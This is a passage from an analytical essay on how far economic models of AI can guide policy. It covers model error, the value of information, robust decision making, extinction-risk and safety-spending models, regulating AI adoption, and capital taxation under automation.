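Every model contains false assumptions, so "wrong" here means inadequate. Ord and colleagues call a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the decision requires. An argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because the model built from that theory is inadequate, or because the calculations contain a mistake. If each of these three parts has a 90% chance of being sound, given that the earlier ones are, the whole argument has only a 73% chance of being sound.

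Each kind of failure happens even in careful work. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. They expected it to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, even though they understood the underlying theory. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in about 88% of them.

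The safety case for an earlier collider put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. That is more than a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the reasoning. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

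The formula's weak point is the chance of the event if the model is wrong. This number has to come from outside the model, and Ord and colleagues admit that for colliders nobody has much idea what it is. For AI, an official could take it from a different model or from expert opinion, but the 15% in the example is still a judgement. Using 1% instead would give a total of 0.3%, and using 50% would give 10%. A reader who distrusts the method can still give it some weight. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that the corrected figure of 3.1% is the right one to use, and otherwise trusts the model, should put the risk at 0.4%, four times the model's figure.

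A second model can reduce the doubt if it fails for different reasons. Suppose two models each put the probability of explosive growth at 0.1%, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and explosive growth is likely only if both are wrong. If their failures are independent, both fail 4% of the time, and the overall probability of explosive growth drops from 3.1% to 0.7%. If both depend on the same faulty equation, they fail together and the probability stays at 3.1%. An official who commissions a second growth model should therefore ask for one with different equations.

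### Ten ignored considerations

Kulveit's example has ten assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, which gives a much more pessimistic estimate of $P(A)$, only 0.6%. The arithmetic is right, but the estimate depends on two premises.

One premise of Kulveit's figure is that the ten assumptions are independent. Many of the usual assumptions about AI seem likely to hold or fail together. If AI systems remain tools, they probably won't own companies, spend money or threaten property rights. If they become independent agents, all of these become more likely at once. Suppose the two futures are equally likely, and each assumption has a 95% chance of holding in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Each assumption still has a 60% chance of holding overall, but the chance that all ten hold is now 30%, about fifty times Kulveit's figure.

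Dependence between assumptions can also make them less likely to all hold. An analysis that requires AI to be both freely copied and permanently scarce could hold in even fewer worlds than Kulveit's calculation suggests.

The other premise is that a single failure always overturns the conclusion, but Kulveit requires only that each failure can overturn it. The table gives the chance that a conclusion survives when each premise is relaxed.

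| Chance that a failed assumption overturns the conclusion | Assumptions independent | Assumptions clustered in two futures |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 50% | 11% | 39% |
| 25% | 35% | 50% |

The 0.6% is therefore close to a worst case. But the conclusion still has an even chance of failing in the most favourable cell, so Kulveit is right that someone who relies on a model with ten doubtful assumptions takes a large risk. The calculation is also a reason to draw narrower conclusions, since fewer of the ten assumptions can overturn them.

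Even if the 0.6% were correct, a model's forecast could still come true for reasons the model left out. Suppose a model puts the chance of explosive growth at 90%, and an official who had never seen the model would put it at 15%. Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, if the model's argument has a 0.6% chance of being sound, she should settle on 15.5%, close to where she started. If it has a 30% chance, she should settle on 37.5%.

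## When a model is worth having for a decision

Raising the official's estimate from 15% to 37.5% matters only if she would then act differently. A model is useful for a decision if at least one of its possible results would change her choice. If none would, economists may still learn something from the model, but she can decide without it.

Korinek (2025) asked the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, what its members' organisations should do now if they knew that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within one to five years. An organisation that would do the same things anyway has little use for a better forecast of the date.

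### A worked example

Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that AI will soon put many office workers out of work, at a cost of £40 billion. Setting up emergency income support in advance would prevent the whole loss, but it costs £10 billion whether or not the disruption happens. Preparing is therefore better when the chance of disruption is above 25%, because the expected loss from doing nothing is then more than £10 billion. At 20%, the expected loss is £8 billion, so the government does nothing.

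Now economists offer a model that predicts either a disruption or no disruption, and is right 80% of the time in both cases. It correctly predicts a disruption in 16% of all cases (80% of 20%) and wrongly predicts one in another 16% (20% of 80%). So when it predicts a disruption, the chance of one is 50%, and the government prepares. When it predicts none, the chance is about 6%, and the government does nothing. The average cost is

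$$0.32\times1+0.04\times4=0.48,$$

where the first term is the cost of preparing and the second is the cost of the disruptions that the model misses. The saving of 0.32 is the value of information, which measures how much better a decision should turn out because someone learned something before making it.

A model that is right 60% of the time predicts a disruption in 44% of cases, and only 27% of those predictions are correct. That is barely above the threshold. The average cost is $0.44+0.08\times4=0.76$, so the model is worth 0.04. In general, if the government acts on a model that is right a share $q$ of the time, the model is worth

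$$1.4q-0.8,$$

which is zero when $q$ is about 57%. A model that is right 55% of the time does contain some information, but even when it predicts a disruption, the chance of one stays below 25%. The government would do nothing either way.

Suppose instead that the 80% model arrives so late that preparing can prevent only half the loss. Preparing then saves 2 if the disruption comes, so the threshold for preparing rises to 50%. The chance of disruption when the model predicts one is also 50%, so preparing and doing nothing cost the same on average. The better model is therefore worth nothing for this decision, and the government would have done better with the rough model if it had arrived in time.

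| Model | Chance of disruption when the model predicts one | Average cost | Value of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.80 | – |
| Right 60% of the time, early | 27% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Right 80% of the time, early | 50% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Right 80% of the time, late | 50% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always right, early | 100% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The rough model is worth more only because the later one takes so long. If preparing could still prevent more than about 56% of the loss when the later model arrived, the later model would be worth more. That threshold would rise to 78% if the rough model were right 70% of the time.

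### Where accuracy pays

Which side of the threshold an estimate falls on matters more than how far it is from the threshold. The government would prepare whether the chance of disruption was 30% or 90%, so narrowing that range would not change its choice. Research that could distinguish 20% from 30% would be worth paying for, because the government would prepare at 30% but not at 20%.

Even estimates that differ widely can lead to the same decision. Acemoglu's inputs imply 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and Aghion and Bunel's imply 0.68. A treasury that would change its spending plans only for at least one extra percentage point would make the same choice with either. However, Aghion and Bunel's highest combination of inputs gives 1.24 points, so this treasury should want to know how plausible that combination is. Making the 0.07 estimate more exact would not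 change its decision.

Sometimes a decision depends only on the direction of an effect. Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the problems he describes, such as falling demand for labour, are "directionally correct" even if full AGI doesn't arrive soon. That could justify cheap preparation, such as working out how to pay benefits to people without an employment record. To decide how large a compensation fund should be, a government would also need to know the size of the effect.

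All these calculations assume that the government knows how often the model is right. If it overestimates the model's accuracy, it can do worse than it would with no model. Suppose the model is no better than a coin toss but the government believes it is right 80% of the time. The government then prepares in half of all cases and fails to prevent half of the disruptions, for an average loss of 0.9. It would have lost 0.8 if it had known the model was useless and ignored it.

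### The cost of delay

Academic economists are slow to publish. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, looked at articles that five leading economics journals published in 2020. These took an average of 26 months from submission to acceptance, compared with 14 months at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and seven at *Nature* and *PNAS*. A tenth of the economics articles took about four years or more.

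Part of this delay may improve the work. Papers that went through more rounds of revision later received more citations. But among papers with the same number of rounds, slower ones didn't attract more attention, which suggests that much of the waiting adds little. In an earlier sample, authors held the slowest tenth of papers for 26 months and journals held them for 18. *AER: Insights*, a newer journal for short papers, accepted articles after about four months on average, so economists can work faster when a journal's rules push them to.

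An average paper takes 26 months to be accepted. At the pace METR measured between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the length of task that AI can complete grows more than fiftyfold in that time. By the time it was accepted, a study of how much an AI assistant helps office workers would describe a product that few of them still used.

Economists partly avoid publication delays by circulating working papers. Hadavand and colleagues doubt that this helps much, since working papers have not passed peer review and there are too many to follow. People use them anyway in the debate about AI. Commentators quoted Acemoglu's estimate from an early draft, for example. His later correction was far too small to affect any plausible decision, but other drafts contain bigger mistakes.

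Some work on advanced AI may not reach the journals. Growiec and the economist Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on economic growth and the risk that AI causes human extinction. Editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees, and when referees did see it, they objected that its probabilities were subjective. Growiec replies that nobody can measure the frequency of an event that would happen only once, and that the argument doesn't need an exact figure. In most of the cases he and Prettner studied, even a very small chance of extinction justifies spending more to prevent it. If he is right, the referees were asking for precision that usually wouldn't change the decision. This is Growiec's account, though, and the paper may have had other faults.

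*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, suggests a more general reason. Economists like to study trade-offs, so a model that ends in total catastrophe may be hard to publish. The guide infers that such questions are probably neglected, which would make work on them more useful to readers outside universities.

In *Economists, mobilize*, METR researcher Joel Becker concludes that economists should treat AI as urgently as they treated COVID-19. He thinks studies of "yesterday's AI" are not a priority, and would rather economists work on when AI will greatly speed up its own development and what governments should do about it. He concedes that some of the pandemic papers weren't very good. Accepting some weak papers is reasonable if quick work is right often enough to pass something like the 57% mark. But it's hard to know whether it is,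 and the pandemic also produced rushed models that people trusted too much.

### Choosing without a trusted model

When nobody knows how often a model is right, an official can look for an option that works tolerably well whichever model is correct. Researchers at RAND developed a version of this called robust decision making. They test each option against many possible futures, often using several models, to find the conditions in which it does badly. Then they change the option to deal with those conditions and test it again.

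In the worked example, suppose the government can pay 0.4 now to build a payment system, then another 0.7 to run it if a disruption begins. The table compares this option with the original ones. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option for what actually happens.

| Option | Cost without a disruption | Cost with a disruption | Largest regret | Average cost at a 20% chance |
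|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Prepare fully now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Build now, run if needed | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.54 |

Building the system now has the lowest average cost if the chance of disruption is anywhere between about 12% and 86%, so officials who disagree strongly about the forecast could still agree on the policy. But if the government noticed the disruption late and the payments prevented only half the loss, the average cost at a 20% chance of disruption would rise to 0.94, more than the cost of doing nothing. The next version of the plan should therefore include faster employment statistics.

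Minimax regret, a simpler rule, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here it also selects building the system now. If the only choices were to prepare fully or do nothing, it would select preparing, because the largest regret from preparing is 1, compared with 3 from doing nothing.

Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so it would lead to preparing at a cost of 1 even if the chance of disruption were 1% and doing nothing would cost only 0.04 on average. The result also depends on who draws up the list of futures. Someone who wants action can justify almost any expense under the rule by adding a future in which the disruption costs 100. If an opponent instead adds a future with no disruption in which preparing does damage worth 5, the rule will lead to doing nothing.

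An official can guard against this by listing the harms of caution alongside the harms of inaction, and leaving out futures that nobody considers likely. She can also report the probability at which the choice changes, so that people argue about whether the chance of disruption is above 25% instead of which worst case to include. These safeguards help defend robust decision making, which can use rough probabilities, but they don't justify applying minimax regret automatically. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost isn't neutral either if someone has made up the probabilities.

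### Korinek's scenarios

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) applied similar thinking to economic policy. He described three futures: one in which AI automates some work but people move into better jobs, one in which AGI arrives in 20 years, and one in which it arrives in five. He gave each a chance of more than 10% but said he was highly uncertain. He recommended that governments test their tax systems, benefits and financial rules against all three, and reform whatever fails. He also suggested a small basic income that governments could increase later, which would put a payment system in place before it was needed.

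Korinek compared the three scenarios using a growth model he built with Donghyun Suh. Output grows much faster in both AGI scenarios than in the ordinary one. Wages rise at first in all three, then collapse in the AGI scenarios when machines can do nearly everything. So an official who relied on wages to tell which scenario she was in might find out too late to prepare. Korinek recommends also watching AI's test results, investment in AI and its use by firms. A model can help officials decide what to measure in this way even if all its dates are wrong.

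In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) held a workshop with Korinek's research group and tried the method on about 50 economists and AI experts. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) report in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that participants worked through two scenarios, one in which firms adopted AI slowly and unevenly and one in which they adopted it very quickly. Participants first assumed that governments changed nothing, then discussed what governments should do. In both scenarios, governments lost revenue from wage taxes and benefits tied to employment worked less well, so participants favoured making support less dependent on having a job.

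Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that policy must perform well across many futures because there is no single "baseline" for AI. But both scenarios in the exercise assumed that AI would be able to do a wide range of mental and physical work by the early 2030s. Advice that works in both is robust to how quickly firms adopt AI, but the exercise didn't test it against a future in which AI itself improves slowly. Korinek's first scenario is closer to such a future.

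### Standards for models in policy

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto published in *Nature*, sets out five rules for modellers and the people who use their work. It cites weather forecasting as an example of good practice. Meteorologists have tested millions of forecasts against what happened, and users know roughly how far to trust them. Growth models of AI have no such record, so users have to judge them by how modellers built and presented them.

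The manifesto's first rule is to mind the assumptions, which means modellers should vary every uncertain part of a model at once, including the equations. When three of the manifesto's authors did this for forecasts of how much farmland will need irrigation, the estimates varied more than fivefold.

The second is to mind the hubris of adding detail. The US Department of Energy assessed a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain with 286 linked models and thousands of inputs. But the time water would take to reach the waste was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, which made the size of the model irrelevant. GATE has the same problem, with a far wider range for the computing needed for full automation. Saltelli told UOC (2020), a Catalan university's news service, that some models become so big and slow that nobody can study their properties.

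The third rule, to mind the framing, means matching a model to its purpose and stating the values built into it. The fourth is to mind the consequences, because a precise number can lead people to ignore everything else. Modellers told the British government to expect 510,000 COVID-19 deaths if it did nothing. When they varied just one input, their estimates ranged from 410,000 to 550,000. The last rule is to mind the unknowns and admit when "there is no number-answer to your question", as the US epidemiologist Anthony Fauci once told a politician.

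In *Policy analysis with incredible certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argued that policy analysts often present predictions as certain when the predictions depend on unsupported assumptions. He named six practices that contribute to this problem.

| Practice | Meaning | What it could look like in work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People treat an official figure as accurate because everyone uses it | A budget office gives AI's effect on output as a single number |
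| Duelling certitudes | Rivals make incompatible predictions, each without expressing doubt | One economist is sure of a tiny effect, another of explosive growth |
| Conflating science and advocacy | Analysts choose assumptions to reach a conclusion they already hold | A modeller adds bottlenecks until growth looks sensible |
| Wishful extrapolation | Analysts apply a finding far outside its original setting | Gains at one firm's call centre stand for the whole economy |
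| Illogical certitude | The conclusion doesn't follow from the analysis | A writer compares an annual growth rate with a ten-year total |
| Media overreach | News reports claim more than the research supports | A headline announces 23% growth without giving GATE's conditions |

In later work, Manski recommends reporting a range that follows from weak but believable assumptions. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range, but fewer people will believe it. A range is often enough to make a decision. If the chance of disruption is between 5% and 15%, the government with a 25% threshold does not need to prepare, and if it is between 30% and 60%, it should. Only a range that includes 25% leaves the choice open and gives the government a reason to pay for more research. Economists often explain the habit of giving a single figure as a response to incentives. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*,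 Manski (2020) finds that such explanations justify the habit in a few limited contexts at most.

Korinek and Suh's model, as Korinek presented it to policymakers, does fairly well by these standards. It is simple enough to explain in a magazine article, and he calls the results an illustration of possibilities, not a precise prediction. He also lists what could slow the transition, including regulations, chip shortages, and a wish to keep people as judges or priests.

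The model does less well on the rule about assumptions. Its three scenarios differ in how far and how fast AI advances, but all of them assume an efficient economy with competitive wages, so comparing them doesn't address structural uncertainty. The three paths also aren't a range in Manski's sense, because the actual path of wages could fall outside all of them. A finance ministry could reasonably use the model to choose which statistics to watch or to justify building a payment system, but it would need other evidence to decide how much the system should pay.

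## Four choices argued from models: safety spending, regulation, capital taxes and interest rates

Korinek and Suh used their model mainly to show officials what to monitor. Other economists have used models to argue for specific policies, such as spending a share of GDP on AI safety, delaying AI in some industries, taxing capital or changing interest rates. These arguments are easier to check than a forecast of growth in 2040, because a reader can change one assumption and see whether the same policy is still best.

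### Extinction risk and the curvature of utility

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones says he made up the 1%. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$v(c)<\frac{g}{\delta},$$

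where $g$ is the growth rate, $\delta$ is the yearly risk, and $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is \$250,000, or about six times average consumption. Since $g/\delta$ is 10, people should start using AI and stop once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the ratio would be 5, and they should never start.

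How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on the curvature of utility, $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones uses the standard function

$$u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

which becomes $\bar u+\ln c$ when $\gamma=1$. In that case, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility. At $\gamma=2$, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has a ceiling. If today's consumption counts as 1, utility at $\gamma=2$ is $7-1/c$. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7.

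At $\gamma=1$, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and exposes them to a total extinction risk of 33%. At $\gamma=2$, they should stop after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a total risk of 4%.

In Jones's second model, the risk is a single event, and consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

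| Curvature $\gamma$ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The ceiling on utility explains the second row. Infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7, so someone whose consumption would otherwise stay at today's level should accept a risk of at most one in seven. Jones's limit is half that because people would get richer even without taking the risk.

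The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. By Jones's equations, halving mortality at $\gamma=2$ would justify a 26% risk even if growth stayed at 2%. The model's strangest result is that the acceptable risk rises above 90% when Jones lowers the discount rate so that the future counts for more. This happens largely because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

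One can argue without a model that extra money matters less to the rich, but the calculation shows how much growth and $\gamma$ each affect the acceptable risk. At $\gamma=2$, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, whereas moving from $\gamma=1.01$ to $\gamma=2$ lowers it by 30. So if utility has a fixed ceiling, disagreements about how rich AI could make everyone are mostly irrelevant to this decision.

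### New goods and the ceiling

In the recorded talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell doubts that the ceiling is fixed. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that more horses raise utility only towards a limit. But a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else, so new kinds of goods must have raised the limit.

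If new goods from AI doubled the ceiling on utility in Jones's example from 7 to 14, someone who would otherwise stay at 6 would accept a risk of up to 57% in exchange for infinite consumption. Without the new goods, they would accept a risk of up to 14%.

New goods also change how wealth affects caution. Suppose people spread their consumption $c$ evenly over $N$ kinds of goods and get utility from each one separately. At $\gamma=2$, Trammell's utility function then gives

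$$v=\frac{c}{N}-1.$$

Today $v$ is 6, so $c/N$ is 7. If consumption rises tenfold and the range of goods stays the same, a year of life becomes worth 69 times consumption, and people become far more careful. If the range of goods also grows tenfold, $v$ stays at 6. If it grows twentyfold, $v$ falls to 2.5, and people would give up a smaller share of their income for safety than they do now.

Trammell uses this point to challenge Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on preventing extinction because they run out of other things worth buying. He concludes that new products weaken the link between wealth and spending on preventing extinction, and that people who care most about the distant future might want to slow the introduction of new products for a while.

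Nobody knows whether AI will mainly supply more of the same goods or new kinds. Data on investors' behaviour can't settle the question because, as Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, financial risk-taking reveals the curvature of utility but not how utility grows over time. The working paper *When GDP Misleads* proposes using the value of a statistical life instead, which economists calculate from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If that value kept rising faster than consumption, it would be some evidence that new goods were not keeping up and that Jones's cautious limits still applied.

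### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI's development as given and asks how much a country should spend to make it safer. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about \$10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth \$100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

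Jones's model adds a curve for how well spending reduces the risk. The baseline assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. This falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk. Across 10 million random combinations of inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was small or spending did little.

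The baseline result fails a simple check, because the recommended spending costs about four times what it is worth. With GDP at about \$85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs about \$134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If a life is valued at \$10 million, that reduction is worth about \$33,000 per person.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version of the paper. Jones values a life at 180 years of consumption but treats the ten years of spending as one period and compares the two directly, which makes safety appear to cost a tenth of what it does. With consistent units, optimal spending is zero under his baseline inputs and becomes positive when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. It is 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%.

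Such risks are plausible. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion may still hold at those estimates, but not at the 1% risk he presents as a conservative baseline. Agrawal and colleagues had called his figure a rigorous justification for substantial spending. This kind of mistake is hard to see once a paper has reduced the result to a single percentage.

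A smaller question, how much a given safety programme must reduce the risk of extinction to justify its cost, can be answered without a model. At \$10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth \$3,400 trillion, so a \$10 billion programme is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about three in a million. Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". This calculation supports his claim if existing research proposals can meet that threshold, but nobody has measured whether they can. An official would learn more from evidence on that point than from a better growth model.

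Jones also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. A blog post adds pauses to the model in *The AI Dilemma*. In August 2025 the post's author reported an error in the code, which had stopped at solutions that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

### Slow adoption when harm is hard to undo

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study whether slowing adoption of a new technology could be best even for a risk-neutral planner. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology that improves by 2% a year or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is, the harm appears after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it by then can't switch back, and they suffer damage worth one to five times their output.

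The planner's estimate of the risk falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. She introduces the new technology in a sector once the extra output is worth more than the expected cost of getting stuck with it, starting with the sectors where harm would be smallest. All sectors have adopted the technology after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, but only after almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

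This is the paper's most surprising result, since a better technology seems like a reason to hurry. Acemoglu and Lensman get this result by assuming that the damage grows as fast as the technology improves and that a stuck sector stays stuck forever. At their discount rate of 4%, an endless loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times the first year's loss. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500 times the first year's loss.

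The result depends on the loss being permanent. The table shows what the same equations give if stuck sectors can escape after 20 years, perhaps because engineers have built a replacement.

| | New technology improves by 2.6% a year | New technology improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a permanent loss, relative to its first year | 71 times | 500 times |
| Time to full adoption if sectors are stuck forever | about 40 years | almost 60 years |
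| Value of a 20-year loss, relative to its first year | 17 times | 20 times |
| Time to full adoption if sectors are stuck for 20 years | about 25 years | about 15 years |

If society can escape the harm after 20 years, the faster technology should spread sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman report a similar reversal when the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there. A regulator who cites their paper therefore has to argue that the harm would be large and close to permanent.

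Other choices in the example also favour delay. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit in the first years. The model also cannot handle technology that improves faster than the discount rate, because the sums become infinite. Acemoglu and Lensman took their growth rates from a forecast that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year. The top of that range would mean 5.6% growth, which is more than the equations allow, and explosive growth would exceed the limit by much more.

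### Learning by waiting or by using

The planner in this model learns over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) analyses the case where harm is discovered only through use.

His model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI would also do damage worth 5, and a benefit in the second period counts for 0.9 as much as one in the first. A planner who learns nothing should use AI only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If a period of full use would reveal any harm and she could then stop, she should go ahead at up to 32%. Above 20% she expects a loss in the first period, but the information she gains makes up for it. (The formula printed in the draft has a minus sign where the proof needs a plus, and the minus sign would give a limit of 46%.) If she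 can't stop once she has started, immediate full adoption is best only below about 12%, though partial adoption can be best at somewhat higher risks.

Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for cyber attacks, which engineers can test in a laboratory. It is less plausible for their own example of harm that would be hard to undo, that chatbots might damage learning in secondary schools, because nobody can find that out without letting some pupils use them. A trial in a few schools would give the regulator most of the information and leave the other schools free to refuse, so both models can support it. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest studying such experiments.

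These models may also overstate the benefit of delay, because they assume the old technology is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that if dangerous technologies already exist, stopping progress is risky too. Progress can bring defences sooner and make people rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may well be high. For example, if existing weapons carried a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe that AI would remove, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. Trammell's point about new goods weakens the argument about wealth, but not the one about defences.

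The model's most useful implication for regulators is that rules on AI may need to differ by sector, and this doesn't depend on the numbers used. Companies bear only some of the harm they cause, so they adopt AI too quickly, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on using AI would slow every company down, but it could not make the platforms wait longer than firms in harmless sectors that gain less from AI. Doing that requires a sector-specific rule, such as a temporary ban where the potential harm is greatest.

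The European Union's AI Act had different rules for high-risk uses before the paper came out, and its drafters reached that approach without the paper's equations. In other work, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm after it happens often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability wouldn't help with damage too large for any company to pay for, which is the kind that motivates Acemoglu and Lensman's work.

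The formal models help with the question of timing. "Be careful with a powerful technology" and "try it and see" both sound sensible, and it's hard to say without equations when each is right. The models reduce the dispute to whether harm would show up before widespread use and how long it would take to undo. A regulator can investigate both questions, one industry at a time, without knowing how fast AI will make the economy grow.

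### Full automation and the tax on capital

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel revived the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality keeps increasing, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When people need each other's labour, a rich family that keeps buying hammers ends up with more hammers than workers can use, so the return on hammers falls and wages rise.

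If machines can do all the work, additional capital no longer needs additional workers to operate it. Forethought's *will automation cause runaway inequality*, an interview with Trammell, describes this as capital and labour becoming "gross substitutes", which means that the elasticity of substitution between them rises above 1. If capital initially earns 35% of income and capital per worker then rises a thousandfold, capital's share falls to almost nothing at an elasticity of 0.5, stays at 35% at 1, and rises to 84% at 1.5 and 98% at 3.

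A high capital share makes an economy unequal only if ownership is unequal, and differences in saving can make ownership more unequal over time. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and one family reinvests 80% of its income while another reinvests 40%. After a century, the first family's fortune has grown 44 times as much as the second's. According to Patel, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably end up controlling all the galaxies.

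Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital, but by the same arithmetic, the effect depends on the tax's design. A flat 50% tax on both families' income slows the divergence, but the gap still grows sevenfold in a century. If only the first family pays the tax, the two fortunes grow at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a consumption tax as the first replacement for taxes on wages, but it would hardly affect the first family, which spends only a fifth of its income. Such a tax could raise plenty of revenue, but it wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating.

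In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht calls an economy with no role for labour a "knife-edge" and objects that taxing capital before the economy reaches that point only hurts workers.

If output follows the standard production function $Y=K^{0.35}L^{0.65}$ and investors always insist on the same return after tax, a 20% tax on income from capital reduces the capital stock by 29% and wages by 11% in the long run. Even if the government gave workers all the revenue, they would be about 2% worse off than without the tax. If investors reacted less strongly to the tax, workers would lose less and might gain.

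Albrecht's argument is strong for an economy like today's, but it weakens long before labour becomes useless. When capital earns 84% of income and wages make up the other 16%, a 20% tax on capital income would raise about 17% of total income before investment responded, enough to double what workers receive. Investment would then grow more slowly, so the main harm from the tax would be slower economic growth. Any elasticity above 1 also pushes capital's share towards 100% as capital accumulates, so labour's share can become very small under a wide range of conditions, even if it never reaches zero.

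Both sides could therefore support a tax that starts low and rises with capital's measured share of income. That share would need to be measured carefully. Albrecht notes that AI equipment loses value quickly as newer models come out, and that investors need compensation for this. If chips lose 30% of their value each year, the first 30 percentage points of their annual return only replace the lost value, and a tax on the whole return would be much heavier than its rate suggests.

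Instead of taxing the richest families, a government could set up a public investment fund. The fund could keep up with them, but only if it also reinvested 80% of its income. If it paid out 60% to citizens each year, it would fall behind as the second family did. A government that wants to use the fund to prevent concentration therefore has to keep the payments small at first, when displaced workers may need them most.

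Politics may be a bigger obstacle than economics. If only one country taxes capital, investors have a reason to build their data centres elsewhere, which is why the essay discusses international coordination. Natural resources can't move, so a single country can tax them more easily. But wealthy owners can also influence the laws that would tax them, and a later parliament could repeal a formula that links the tax rate to capital's share. In his summary, Patel says that he and Trammell "don't see an obvious solution".

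Most of this argument can be made in words, and equations won't persuade readers who reject full automation. The formal version is more useful for the decades before full automation, when the seemingly opposed views "tax the machines" and "taxing capital hurts workers" can each be right, depending on capital's share of income.

### Growth, inflation and interest rates

Central banks have to set interest rates whatever they believe about AI, and two common arguments support opposite choices. One is that AI will raise growth, which raises interest rates. The other is that AI will make goods cheaper, which lowers inflation and lets central banks cut rates.

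The first argument uses a standard relation,

$$r=\rho+\gamma g,$$

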